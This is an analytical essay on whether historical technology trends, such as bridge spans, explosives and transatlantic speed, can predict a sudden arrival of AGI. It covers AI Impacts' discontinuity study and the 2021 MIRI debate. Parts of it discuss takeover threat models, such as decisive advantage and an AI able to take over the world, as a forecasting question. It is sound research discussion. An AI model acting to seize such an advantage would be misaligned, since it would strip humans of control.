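# Can past technology trends say anything about the first AGI?

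## How jumps in technology are measured, and where the method stops

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including science. Forecasters disagree about when the first AGI will arrive, and about whether it will be one more step in a run of small improvements or a single advance far ahead of anything before it. An abrupt arrival could leave everyone else no time to react, and could give whoever got there first a lead that nobody could close. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that there arguably has to be a large jump in progress somewhere for one party to gain a decisive advantage, or for the outcome to depend on a single deployment. If such jumps almost never happen, those scenarios deserve less attention in planning.

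Over about five years, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal, Daniel Kokotajlo and others collected past trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They checked how often a single advance put a measure of progress well above what its past trend predicted. They call such an advance a discontinuity, or a jump. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), describes the purpose as finding a baseline expectation for AI, which evidence about AI itself could then move up or down.

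### From a trend to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers began by collecting about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from Facebook, Quora, a bounty on their own site and image searches for steep-looking graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they had to choose what to measure. A new cotton gin, for example, might raise the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day, or cut the cost of cleaned cotton. The choice often depended on which data they could find.

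The researchers then estimate the past rate of progress. They judge whether the measure has been growing linearly (by a fixed amount each year) or exponentially (by a fixed percentage each year), and lean towards exponential when the case is unclear. They use the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant stretch, not a line of best fit. Finally, they compare the new point with that rate. In AI Impacts' illustration, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

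In symbols, suppose the measure went from *m*₀ in year *t*₀ to *m*₁ in year *t*₁, and a new advance takes it to *m*₂ in year *t*₂. The size of the jump in years is then:

- on a linear trend, (*m*₂ − *m*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where *r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀);
- on an exponential trend, (ln *m*₂ − ln *m*₁) / *g* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where *g* = (ln *m*₁ − ln *m*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

Both formulas divide by the past rate of progress, and the method's main limit comes from that division.

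*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the longest suspension bridge span as a real example. The record grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat it by more than 500 metres, which is over a century of progress at that pace.

AI Impacts reports every jump of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is robust, meaning that it lies outside any plausible extension of the past trend. Many historical records are so sparse or noisy that a point can land a century ahead of the best guess without giving anyone reason to be surprised. The method also subtracts elapsed time, so it finds no jump when a hundred years without progress end in a single advance that makes up all the missing progress.

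### How much depends on the curve

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case in the collection. The measure is the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this factor rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years of chemical explosives, then reached around 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945.

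This simplified calculation uses those rounded figures and is not AI Impacts' own. If past progress is treated as linear, explosives improved by 1.5 units per thousand years, so the bomb's gain of 4,498 units equals about 3 million years of progress at that rate. If past progress is treated as exponential, explosives quadrupled every thousand years. The bomb multiplied the record by 2,250, which is about 5.6 quadruplings, or 5,600 years of progress.

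AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a figure of about seven thousand years. That figure is also based on an exponential trend, and differs from 5,600 only because its data start in the year 800 and put the best chemical explosive slightly below 2. AI Impacts adds that a linear trend, or an exponential that ignores early gunpowder, would still give more than three thousand years. This is true but understates the spread, because the linear trend gives millions of years.

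On any of these curves, 1945 was a jump. In milder cases, the choice of curve can determine whether there was much of a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But Grace points out that warship size had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the warship records contain no jumps.

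Hindsight complicates the choice further. When aircraft first crossed the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, nobody could tell whether steamships had been getting faster linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which makes the flight centuries early. Korzekwa notes that a forecaster at the time might well have drawn an exponential, and would have been wrong by much less. AI Impacts mostly chose to describe what happened rather than simulate what people could have predicted. That is reasonable, but it means that the size of a jump in years does not directly measure how surprised a competent forecaster would have been.

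The choice of measure can matter even more than the choice of curve. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but it may not have improved energy per dollar at all. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb delivered the energy of a ton of TNT for about $16,800 in 2014 money, leaving out the cost of the Manhattan Project, while a ton of TNT cost around $10,400. These numbers are rough (the TNT price is from 1920 and covers only the explosive, with no casing), and there is no long price series to fit a curve to, but they give no sign of a leap in energy per dollar.

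### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

By April 2020 the project had covered 38 trends. Grace reported ten events that each produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years in at least one of them:

| Event | Measure | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
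| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit mass | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 500 |
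| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but Grace did not count them as robust because the past trend was too unclear. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

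AI Impacts picked its trends because somebody thought they might contain jumps, so the 32% figure is not a base rate, which is how often an event happens within a reference class (the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one). Four of the ten large events also come from the single topic of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts states that it was not trying to measure frequency within a well-specified reference class, and Grace writes that 32% could "at best inform an upper bound" for an arbitrary trend. Even the upper bound is uncertain, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that window.

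Sempere (2020), in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve of them (24%) seemed to show a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that about a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes 4 in 50, or roughly 10% in Sempere's rounding. Although this sample is better, the measurement is worse because Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia entry. Still, one would expect a figure well below 32% without hand-picking.

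The study's 32% figure is the chance that a trend has a large robust jump somewhere in its recorded past, which may be centuries long. The rate per trend per year was about 0.1%. For AGI, the question is whether one particular level of ability will arrive in a jump. The most relevant figure for that is probably the share of all progress that came through large robust jumps, which Grace puts at around 14%, with the same bias in the sample.

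Even so, jumps are not vanishingly rare. AI Impacts had earlier described an "extremely low base rate", when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the fuller search, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the team then received better suggestions and found jumps in places where it had not been looking.

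The 16 trends about features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Explosives fit the pattern, with a ratio to TNT of 4,500 in 1945 and 5 million by 1960, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Grace calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the first sign of a faster trend, which matters more than the years of progress gained in the jump itself.

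One commenter on Sempere's post rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight almost anything looks continuous on some graph. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the standpoint of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. This is a fair complaint about the word "continuous", since a smooth curve that a few specialists could have plotted doesn't help people who first learn of it when the ships arrive. The complaint applies less to AI Impacts, which uses the data more narrowly to ask whether someone extrapolating the right trend would have been badly wrong.

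### A trend that starts at zero

AI Impacts tests a data point for a jump only if at least two points come before it, because otherwise there is no trend to compare it with. The first point in a series therefore cannot count as a jump, however remarkable the achievement it records. For example, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* begins its series in 1903, so the first aeroplane is only the starting point. The only jump of more than ten years in that series came from a British jet in 1956.

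The formulas break down if we fill in the missing history with zeros, for example by treating the top speed of aeroplanes before the first aeroplane as zero. If every past value is zero, the past rate *r* is also zero. The linear formula divides by *r*, so any positive value, however small, comes out as infinitely many years of progress. The exponential formula fails one step earlier, because zero has no logarithm and no percentage growth can turn zero into a positive number.

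Replacing the zeros with very small numbers does not help. If a measure rises from 0.001 to 0.002 over a century and then leaps to 1, the leap equals about 100,000 years of progress on a linear trend and 900 on an exponential one. If the two early values were a thousand times smaller, the leap to 1 would equal about 100 million years on the linear trend and 1,900 on the exponential. The size of the jump is therefore meaningful only if the early values are real measurements, not numbers a researcher made up to avoid a zero.

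AI Impacts illustrated this problem with a deliberately trivial example. On the day the factory made its first Xootr, a brand of kick scooter, the number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to at least one. By the project's method of counting, that was infinitely many years of progress in one step. Every measure that begins at zero has one such jump, though they are less frequent for wider categories such as scooters in general. The group left these zero-to-one transitions out of its count so that it could deal with them separately. It discussed them under the name "starting high", arguing that a new technology is unlikely to score high at once on a measure that matters without also causing a jump in some older measure.

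It was sensible to leave out jumps from zero. Their scores are infinite, which doesn't show how important they were. If the measure is simply how many exist, the first Xootr and the first atomic bomb get the same score. The bomb has a finite, meaningful score only on a scale that already covered a thousand years of chemical explosives. But leaving out jumps from zero also limits what the results cover. The 32%, the 14% and the 0.1% a year all describe measures that were already above zero and had a past rate of progress. They apply to the first AGI only on a measure where earlier technology, or earlier AI, has a record of the same kind.

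## The case that past trends say nothing about the first AGI

In September 2021, a group of AI researchers argued for several days on a Discord server about how suddenly AGI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the logs. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected AGI to arrive abruptly. Paul Christiano was the leading gradualist, meaning he expected AI to reach and pass human level through many small steps, which might still follow each other quickly. Christiano relied partly on the history of other technologies, including the AI Impacts results. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that this history has almost no bearing on AGI. Their objection would stand even if AI Impacts had plenty of data, chose the right trends and measured them perfectly.

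### Yudkowsky and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903, which flew after earlier powered aeroplanes had failed to. He doubted that people at the time could have predicted it from a long story about travel and industry, though anyone can fit it into such a story with hindsight. He expects AGI to be the same sort of event, one that happens one day without being the climax of a trend.

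His other case was human intelligence, which appeared in one species and was not part of a pattern across the rest of nature. He imagined forecasters, when hominids first appeared, comparing how high different species fly and using the spread to calculate how surprising it would be for one of them to leave the atmosphere. They could do the statistics perfectly and still learn nothing about spaceflight.

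He did allow that a trend is a good guide if the graph is steady, the forecaster knows what a given level on it corresponds to, and that level is close compared with the length of the graph so far. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later focused on the second condition in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence. Adding a little uranium to a pile smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces, but the chain reaction dies out if that number is just below one and runs away if it is just above. Human brains likewise grew gradually, to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with much the same parts. A smooth curve of AI progress could therefore pass through a threshold whose position nobody knows. This claim is more modest than saying there is no trend at all, and easier to defend.

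Even a closer reference class than bridges and ships seems to leave forecasters without a base rate for AGI. In an earlier essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky offered the origin of life and the beginning of human design as the only two precedents for self-improving AI. In 2021 he still thought that natural selection, humans and AGI formed an obvious set, but he said its members were too few and too different for a proper statistical forecast. That seems right, so any probability would have to come from a theory of how intelligence works.

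The Flyer example, though, confuses failing to foresee when an aeroplane would first fly with failing to foresee how much the first one would matter. Christiano accepted the example but drew the opposite lesson, because the first aeroplane did so little for travel.

### Bensinger and the superbomb of 1800

Bensinger agreed that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but disputed that it would also be unimpressive compared with the AI that came just before it. He asked what physical mechanism could enforce a general law that first versions are weak. He argued that a prototype's power depends on the details of its mechanism, not on what people find impressive, so the first aeroplane, the first nuclear bomb and the first AGI could differ enormously in how powerful they are.

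Bensinger asked the others to imagine someone in 1800 who learns from an alien that entirely new physics will one day allow bombs that can destroy at least a city. This person has to estimate how likely the first such bomb is to ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought that the past sizes of boats and buildings would barely help with the estimate, and that even crude physical reasoning would help more. The Earth did survive the first atomic bombs in 1945, and he allowed that a clever person in 1800 might at most have had grounds to suspect that it would.

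Bensinger made the same point about AI by asking whether some algorithm within reach, different from current approaches, can reason about science as well as a human without vast computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the world, like a fact of mathematics. He saw no reason to expect larger jumps in bridge spans or ship sizes in a universe where it exists than in one where it doesn't.

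Bayes' rule shows what follows. Let *A* mean that the algorithm exists, and *B* that bridges, ships and the rest mostly improved smoothly. Then:

P(*A* | *B*) / P(not *A* | *B*) = [P(*A*) / P(not *A*)] × [P(*B* | *A*) / P(*B* | not *A*)]

If smooth progress in bridges is equally likely either way, the last fraction equals one, and looking at the bridges doesn't change the odds on the algorithm. Anyone who uses the bridges as evidence has to explain why the fraction is less than one.

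Bensinger suggested two possible explanations himself. People may be biased towards expecting leaps, in which case a long record of smooth progress should make them distrust their own arguments for the next leap. Or the world may be hard to exploit, so that a single insight rarely achieves much in any field, including AI. He thought both explanations were too weak to justify much confidence, because once you know a shop is a bookshop, you stop worrying that most shops don't sell books. He defined AGI as an attempt to reproduce whatever lets humans do biochemistry and particle physics, neither of which their ancestors needed, and that ability has already transformed the planet once.

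None of this is an argument that a jump is likely. Bensinger said he would not be puzzled by someone who gave Yudkowsky's sort of scenario a 25% chance, but he was puzzled by people who dismissed it or put it at 5% on the grounds that the field of machine learning is fairly efficient.

### Where to start when the details are unknown

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, restated the argument as a rule that when there is what he called a "zero-to-one transition", people have to forecast by reasoning about the technology itself. He accepted part of the rule but disagreed about what to believe before that reasoning has produced any conclusions.

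Shah supposed, for the sake of argument, that one technology in twenty has some dramatic property, such as an immediate large effect on the world, and that nuclear weapons were that one. Someone in 1800 should then start with a probability of about 5% for a bomb that destroys the Earth. Hearing that the bomb uses entirely new physics is a good reason to raise that estimate, and Shah agreed that reference classes are harder to use at that point. For AI, he also started at 5% but saw no comparable detail that justified moving far from it. The 5% is itself an assumption, and it would be 10% if the imagined class had ten members or 1% if it had a hundred.

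Shah defended starting this way with an example about a woman called Alice. A random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. You know only that she is a real person living in the United States. You can still put the chance below 10%, and offer bets at ten to one to anyone who knows no more than you do. Learning that she loves Halloween would raise your estimate a little, learning that she runs a haunted house every year would raise it a lot, and seeing the skeleton would raise it to nearly 100%. The best way to find out about Alice is to study her rather than her neighbours, but until you have done so, other people's homes are your only evidence, and it would be a mistake to treat the answer as completely unknown.

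The example shows that ignorance does not justify refusing to give a number. It is less helpful for choosing the number, because everyone agrees that Alice's home belongs with other homes, but Bensinger disputed whether AGI belongs with ships and telescopes. He also did not think we were ignorant in the relevant way, since we can look at humans. Shah replied that he could not see why a human brain should be a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

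Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, gave a more direct reason why bridges might be relevant to algorithms. Past inventions, he argued, are a sample from the space of possible ideas, and that sample includes earlier computer science. It shows that one useful idea does not usually outweigh the rest. When thousands of people each add something, the law of large numbers smooths out the total. If progress were the sum of 10,000 independent contributions of similar size and variability, its relative fluctuations would be a tenth as large as with 100 contributions. A secret algorithm with no slightly worse predecessors would break this pattern, and it would have to appear just as AI was starting to speed up its own development. Shulman called that a "separate, additional miracle". He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI improved AI, but saw no need to assume a giant leap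 as well.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Shah co-wrote, describes a similar mechanism. Heavy investment splits a field into many subproblems. If they all have to be solved, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they can substitute for each other, overall progress is a sum of partly independent gains, which varies less than any one of them. The paper cites AI Impacts for the rarity of large jumps, but acknowledges that this evidence may not apply after a large enough paradigm shift, which could create an entirely new set of subproblems. It also measures smoothness against computing power, data and research effort, so a sudden change in calendar time would not contradict its claim of smooth progress if those inputs had surged too.

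That concession gives Bensinger most of what he wanted. He objected to arguments from efficient research because prices in even a perfectly efficient market can't reflect facts nobody has discovered. Thousands of people working hard on AI will smooth out progress on the approaches they are pursuing. A better approach could still exist, although an easy one is less likely to have gone unnoticed with so many people in the field.

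Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found it fairly convincing that facts about physics have little to do with facts about intelligence, but he thought history is also evidence about the people who make forecasts and discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. And if people usually exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones, they may be doing so again with AGI.

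Bensinger answered that neither lesson would have helped much in 1800. Knowing whether a nuclear bomb requires one great insight or many small ones does not tell you its explosive yield. As for bias, he thought a forecaster would do better to attempt the physics than to weigh one suspected bias against another. He is right about yield, but a jump is a gap between a new technology and its predecessors, and a technology developed in small steps will usually have more predecessors. Ngo's first point therefore still has some weight. It has limits, though, because physicists took many small steps towards nuclear weapons and the first bomb was still an enormous jump.

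### Twelve jumps in fifty technologies

When MIRI published the discussion, Nuño Sempere commented that the 5% was too low, citing the 24% from his own survey, and posted the full table. Shah went through the twelve big discontinuities and said which he thought were relevant to AI, but warned that he knew little about most of these fields.

| Technology | Where Sempere saw a big jump | Shah's response |
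|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Wright brothers | Went from zero to one; little impact at first |
| Nuclear technology | The first atomic bomb, then the hydrogen bomb | Went from zero to one, with a huge impact |
| Petroleum | Rapid growth from about 1850 | The amount used is the wrong measure |
| Printing | Gutenberg | Counts, partly because few had tried to improve copying |
| Spaceflight | The start of the space race | Went from zero to one, after huge effort |
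| Rockets | Spinning rockets, better nozzles, perhaps the V-2 | Sounds relevant, but needs numbers |
| Aluminium | Two cheap industrial processes | Probably counts |
| Radar | Wartime development | More effort brought more progress |
| Radio | Marconi, then transistors | Very fast, but through frequent innovations |
| Automobile | Ford's speed of production | Few had tried to speed it up before |
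| Transistor | The MOSFET, the type behind modern chips | Slower and less reliable at first, so no jump |
| Polymerase chain reaction | The invention itself | Went from zero to one, or nearly |

Sempere marked the transistor only as a "maybe", and without it the count is 11 in 50, or 22%. He also counted powered flight and the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, as jumps simply because someone invented them. AI Impacts excludes such cases unless they also changed an existing measure. Dropping those two as well leaves nine, or 18%.

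Sempere treated inventions inconsistently, even if he was right to include them because they are what the objection is about. He judged that neither the telephone nor photography had a jump, though both also started from zero. His 24% mixes how often an existing trend breaks sharply with how often a new invention strikes a well-read observer as a break. Neither survey measured how often the first working version of a new kind of thing is already powerful, which is what one would want to know for AGI.

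The stricter figure of about 10% that Sempere derived from his survey can be checked only roughly, because the check rests on seven cases. A member of the AI Impacts team, commenting on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, noted that the project had already investigated seven technologies that Sempere marked as big jumps and had found large, robust jumps in three. That is slightly more than the one in three he had guessed, and would imply about five technologies in 50. The same commenter warned that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere inside it is more likely than a jump in any particular one.

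The yearly rate is even less settled. Counting from the first mention of each technology, Sempere found an average wait of 1,055 years before a big jump, or about 0.1% a year. When he left out printing and started counting no earlier than 1750, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year.

Shah was happy to accept 24% for a big jump at some point in a field's history. For AGI he went much lower, for four reasons:

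- The question is whether a jump will come around human level in particular, and a 5% chance there is compatible with 24% over the whole history.
- People have worked on AI for some 60 years, with a great deal of effort, so they have probably found the easy gains.
- Nobody can point to anything that should cause a jump. With nuclear weapons and spaceflight he thought people could have seen the reason in advance, though he admitted this might be hindsight.
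- The jump in dispute is enormous, comparable to a first city-destroying bomb that also destroys the Earth.

Together these would take him well below 5%, even before he allows for the whole approach being wrong. The first reason has the strongest arithmetic. If a field's history had ten equal stretches and a jump were equally likely in each, a 24% chance overall would mean a 2.4% chance in any one of them. But Yudkowsky would deny that the stretches are alike, because he thinks something special happens at general intelligence. The second reason has a similar weakness, because 60 years of effort use up the easy gains only on the problems people were working on.

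Sempere moved in the other direction, from his stricter 10% up to about 30% for a large jump in AI, partly because he saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a possible example. He said that he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. The two men's figures are not directly comparable, since Sempere's covers any large jump in AI and Shah's covers a far bigger one at a particular point. Still, both started from the survey and ended with figures that depended mostly on their views about AI.

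### Whether AGI is a different kind of thing

Shah said his third reason was the main disagreement. He had the impression that Yudkowsky regards general intelligence as a different sort of thing from what neural networks do, which would be the counterpart of new physics in the bomb example. Shah was "pretty unconvinced" of this. Bensinger agreed that this was the right question to focus on. He thought there might well be facts showing that AGI is mostly a bigger GPT-3, or that a long chain of slightly less general systems will come before it. But those would be facts about computer science and human cognition, and a hundred examples of technologies that didn't take over the world, such as steam engines and telescopes, could not establish them.

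New physics is an imperfect match for Yudkowsky's view. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that he seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. She asked why AGI couldn't then come from gradually improving existing methods. He replied that the Wright Flyer didn't need an unprecedented kind of steel to be a new thing in the world. So he thought a jump could come from familiar ingredients, but he didn't expect them to be enough. He predicted that AGI would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four, and would not come from adding layers to existing networks.

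In a later exchange, Bensinger put the disagreement with Christiano in a form easier to test. Both think that AGI is an invention and that every invention has a moment when it goes from not working to working. They may disagree about whether that moment is still to come or has already passed, in which case AI companies now only have to improve what they have.

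## The replies of Katja Grace and Paul Christiano

Past trends could be relevant to AGI even if it has not been invented yet. Gradualists offer two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Grace's group, AI Impacts, argues that any machine that matters has to change some older measure for which there is already data. Christiano argues that first versions are feeble, which is a claim about how much power the first AGI would have. AI Impacts' argument is about where that power would show up, so it could be right even if the first AGI were enormously powerful.

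### Measures that are older than the machine

AI Impacts uses roller coasters to explain the worry about "starting high", where the first version of a technology already scores high on a measure that matters. The first roller coaster added one to the number of roller coasters, but it also raised the most joy anyone had got from riding one from zero to some positive amount, and the record of past jumps doesn't limit how large that amount could be. Some features clearly do start high. For example, the first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first.

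The first AGI might start high on a measure more important than width. It would be the first member of an unusually new class of technology, and if a mature AGI would far outdo anything we have, perhaps a minimal one would too. Half an AGI may also be as useless as half a word processor, in which case nobody would see a weak AGI at work before a capable one.

AI Impacts answers that if a new ability is important, people were already pursuing the same end by other means. The group finds it hard to imagine an AGI with some new trait that revolutionises the economy but causes no jump in, say, the ability to turn resources into profit. That ability has been above zero for a long time, so any jump in it has a finite size. AI Impacts also expects broader measures to be smoother, with fewer jumps in scooter miles per dollar than in Xootr miles per dollar, and fewer still in transport miles per dollar.

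This removes the division by zero, but the conclusion that a jump is unlikely depends entirely on jumps being rare in broad measures. AI Impacts made the argument before it searched more fully and found that jumps were more common than it had thought. The jumps were concentrated in narrow measures, though, which supports its argument. Trends about product features averaged two large jumps each, robust or not, while the other trends averaged 0.3.

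AI Impacts also has an economic reason to expect broad measures to be smooth. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second, extra speed otherwise helps only slightly, and the best existing gun reaches 100 metres a second. A manufacturer could charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so it would be worth spending nearly a hundred times as much to produce it. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the buyer would get a gun a hundred times as useful for about a hundred times the price. The group calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it, though nuclear weapons seem to fit.

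But people only spend money on gains they expect. Grace's impression is that by the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. If the physics had allowed a cheap bomb, its value could have jumped as well, and nothing in the gun argument rules that out. Bensinger's undiscovered algorithm is a case of this kind.

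Costs also tend to fall after the first success. Christiano thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made nuclear weapons significantly better per dollar at destruction or deterrence, "but not totally insane". Heavy spending may therefore turn a jump in value into several years of very fast growth. That is better than a jump, though most people wouldn't call it gradual.

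AI Impacts listed what would make it take "starting high" more seriously:

- a technology that started high on an interesting measure without causing a jump in any broader one;
- historical data showing that technologies which ended up valuable tended to start high or to cause jumps;
- further arguments that AGI is especially likely to start high.

A finding that human ability spans a very narrow range on some important dimension would also make it reconsider whether AI might suddenly become far more valuable on overtaking people. A small improvement could then take AI from worse than nearly everyone to better than nearly everyone.

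### Flight and missiles

The aeroplane is Yudkowsky's own example, so it makes a fair test. The relevant older measure is the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which passenger liners had been gradually raising for about eighty years. The Wright Flyer's top speed was around 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for a liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to report as a jump.

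The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic required about 1,600 miles. By the time an aeroplane had the range, in 1919, aeroplanes had also become much faster. The transatlantic speed record therefore rose by sixteen years' worth of improvement at once, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

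AI Impacts was right that the invention would show up as a jump in an older measure. But the jump came long after the first aeroplane, and anyone who followed only the transatlantic record would have had no warning of it. They would have needed to follow the range and speed of aeroplanes, which was a narrow and very young trend in 1910. So a long, smooth record on a broad measure gives little assurance that no jump is coming if a new technology is improving quickly but doesn't yet affect that measure.

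The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7. Early missiles of this type travelled at around 11,000 miles per hour, and cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a certain speed to cover a certain distance. On a flat Earth with no air, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* has

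range *R* = *v*² / *g*, and average speed over the ground = *v* / √2 = √(*gR* / 2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this gives an average of about 7,900 miles per hour, close to Grace's own estimate of 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile that could only just cross the Atlantic would therefore have beaten the aircraft of the 1950s by hundreds of years of progress.

Grace thinks people could plausibly have forecast this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and physics determined how fast a rocket had to go to reach another continent. The jump wasn't inevitable, since slower progress in rocketry would have given aeroplanes time to catch up. But someone plotting both trends could have seen roughly what would happen when they crossed.

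### How often the newcomer makes the jump

Flight and missiles are two of the ten large robust jumps on Grace's list. The count below is an interpretation of that list, not a result Grace reported. By that count, there were five cases where a new kind of thing entered a measure that something else had dominated.

| Newcomer | What it overtook | Earlier versions of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Ships | Telegraphs on land |
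| Transatlantic aeroplane, 1919 | Ocean liners | Sixteen years of aeroplanes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Chemical explosives | None |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Aircraft | Shorter-range rockets |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting alloys | A related ceramic, found in 1986 |

Including the second telegraph cable would bring the count to six, but it repeated what the first had done. The pyramid might also count, as the earliest colossal stone structure in Egypt. The *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge were bigger or more extreme versions of familiar things.

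New kinds of technology made half of the large jumps, which is a lot and weakens any suggestion that they enter existing measures without a jump. However, the last column matters more for AGI, because it shows whether the jump came with the first working example of its kind. Only nuclear weapons jumped that early. The first ceramic superconductor worked up to about 30 degrees above absolute zero, which was close to the existing trend. A related ceramic passed 90 degrees a year later, so there was some warning of the jump, though not much.

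The telegraph also shows that a huge jump can make little practical difference. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable stopped working after roughly a month.

Some important new technologies also produced no robust jump in the measures the researchers tried. Penicillin did not produce one in American syphilis cases or deaths. It seems to have been only slightly more effective than the previous drug, with the main improvement being that it was much less unpleasant to take. The price of books fell sharply when the printing press arrived, but a similar fall had happened not long before, apparently because paper replaced parchment. The press had a clearer effect on the number of books, which grew faster.

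These examples show why a forecaster of AGI needs to know what share of new kinds of things cause jumps. The figure of five out of ten is instead the share of jumps that came from new kinds of things. Nobody has counted all the new kinds of things that entered an old measure without causing a jump. Grace's list of open questions includes how often a "new kind of thing" is responsible for jumps.

### Christiano's slightly worse version

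Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AGI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better version. He also argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and collecting the profits in the meantime. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

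In the 2021 debate, Christiano described this as a difference between innovation and industry. A couple of people can produce an innovation such as the Wright Flyer because it is worth little at first, so few others are working on it. Making it important takes much more work. By then, large companies are competing to improve it, the easy gains are gone, and progress becomes predictable. He saw deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a typical industry.

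Ajeya Cotra explained Christiano's position by comparison with Kitty Hawk, the place in North Carolina where the Flyer flew. In Christiano's view, the Kitty Hawk moment for transformative AI has already happened, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, and AI is now in the equivalent of the long period in which aircraft became useful. AlexNet fits the comparison because it was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Cotra added that Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height of a flight, which hardly anyone was trying to increase.

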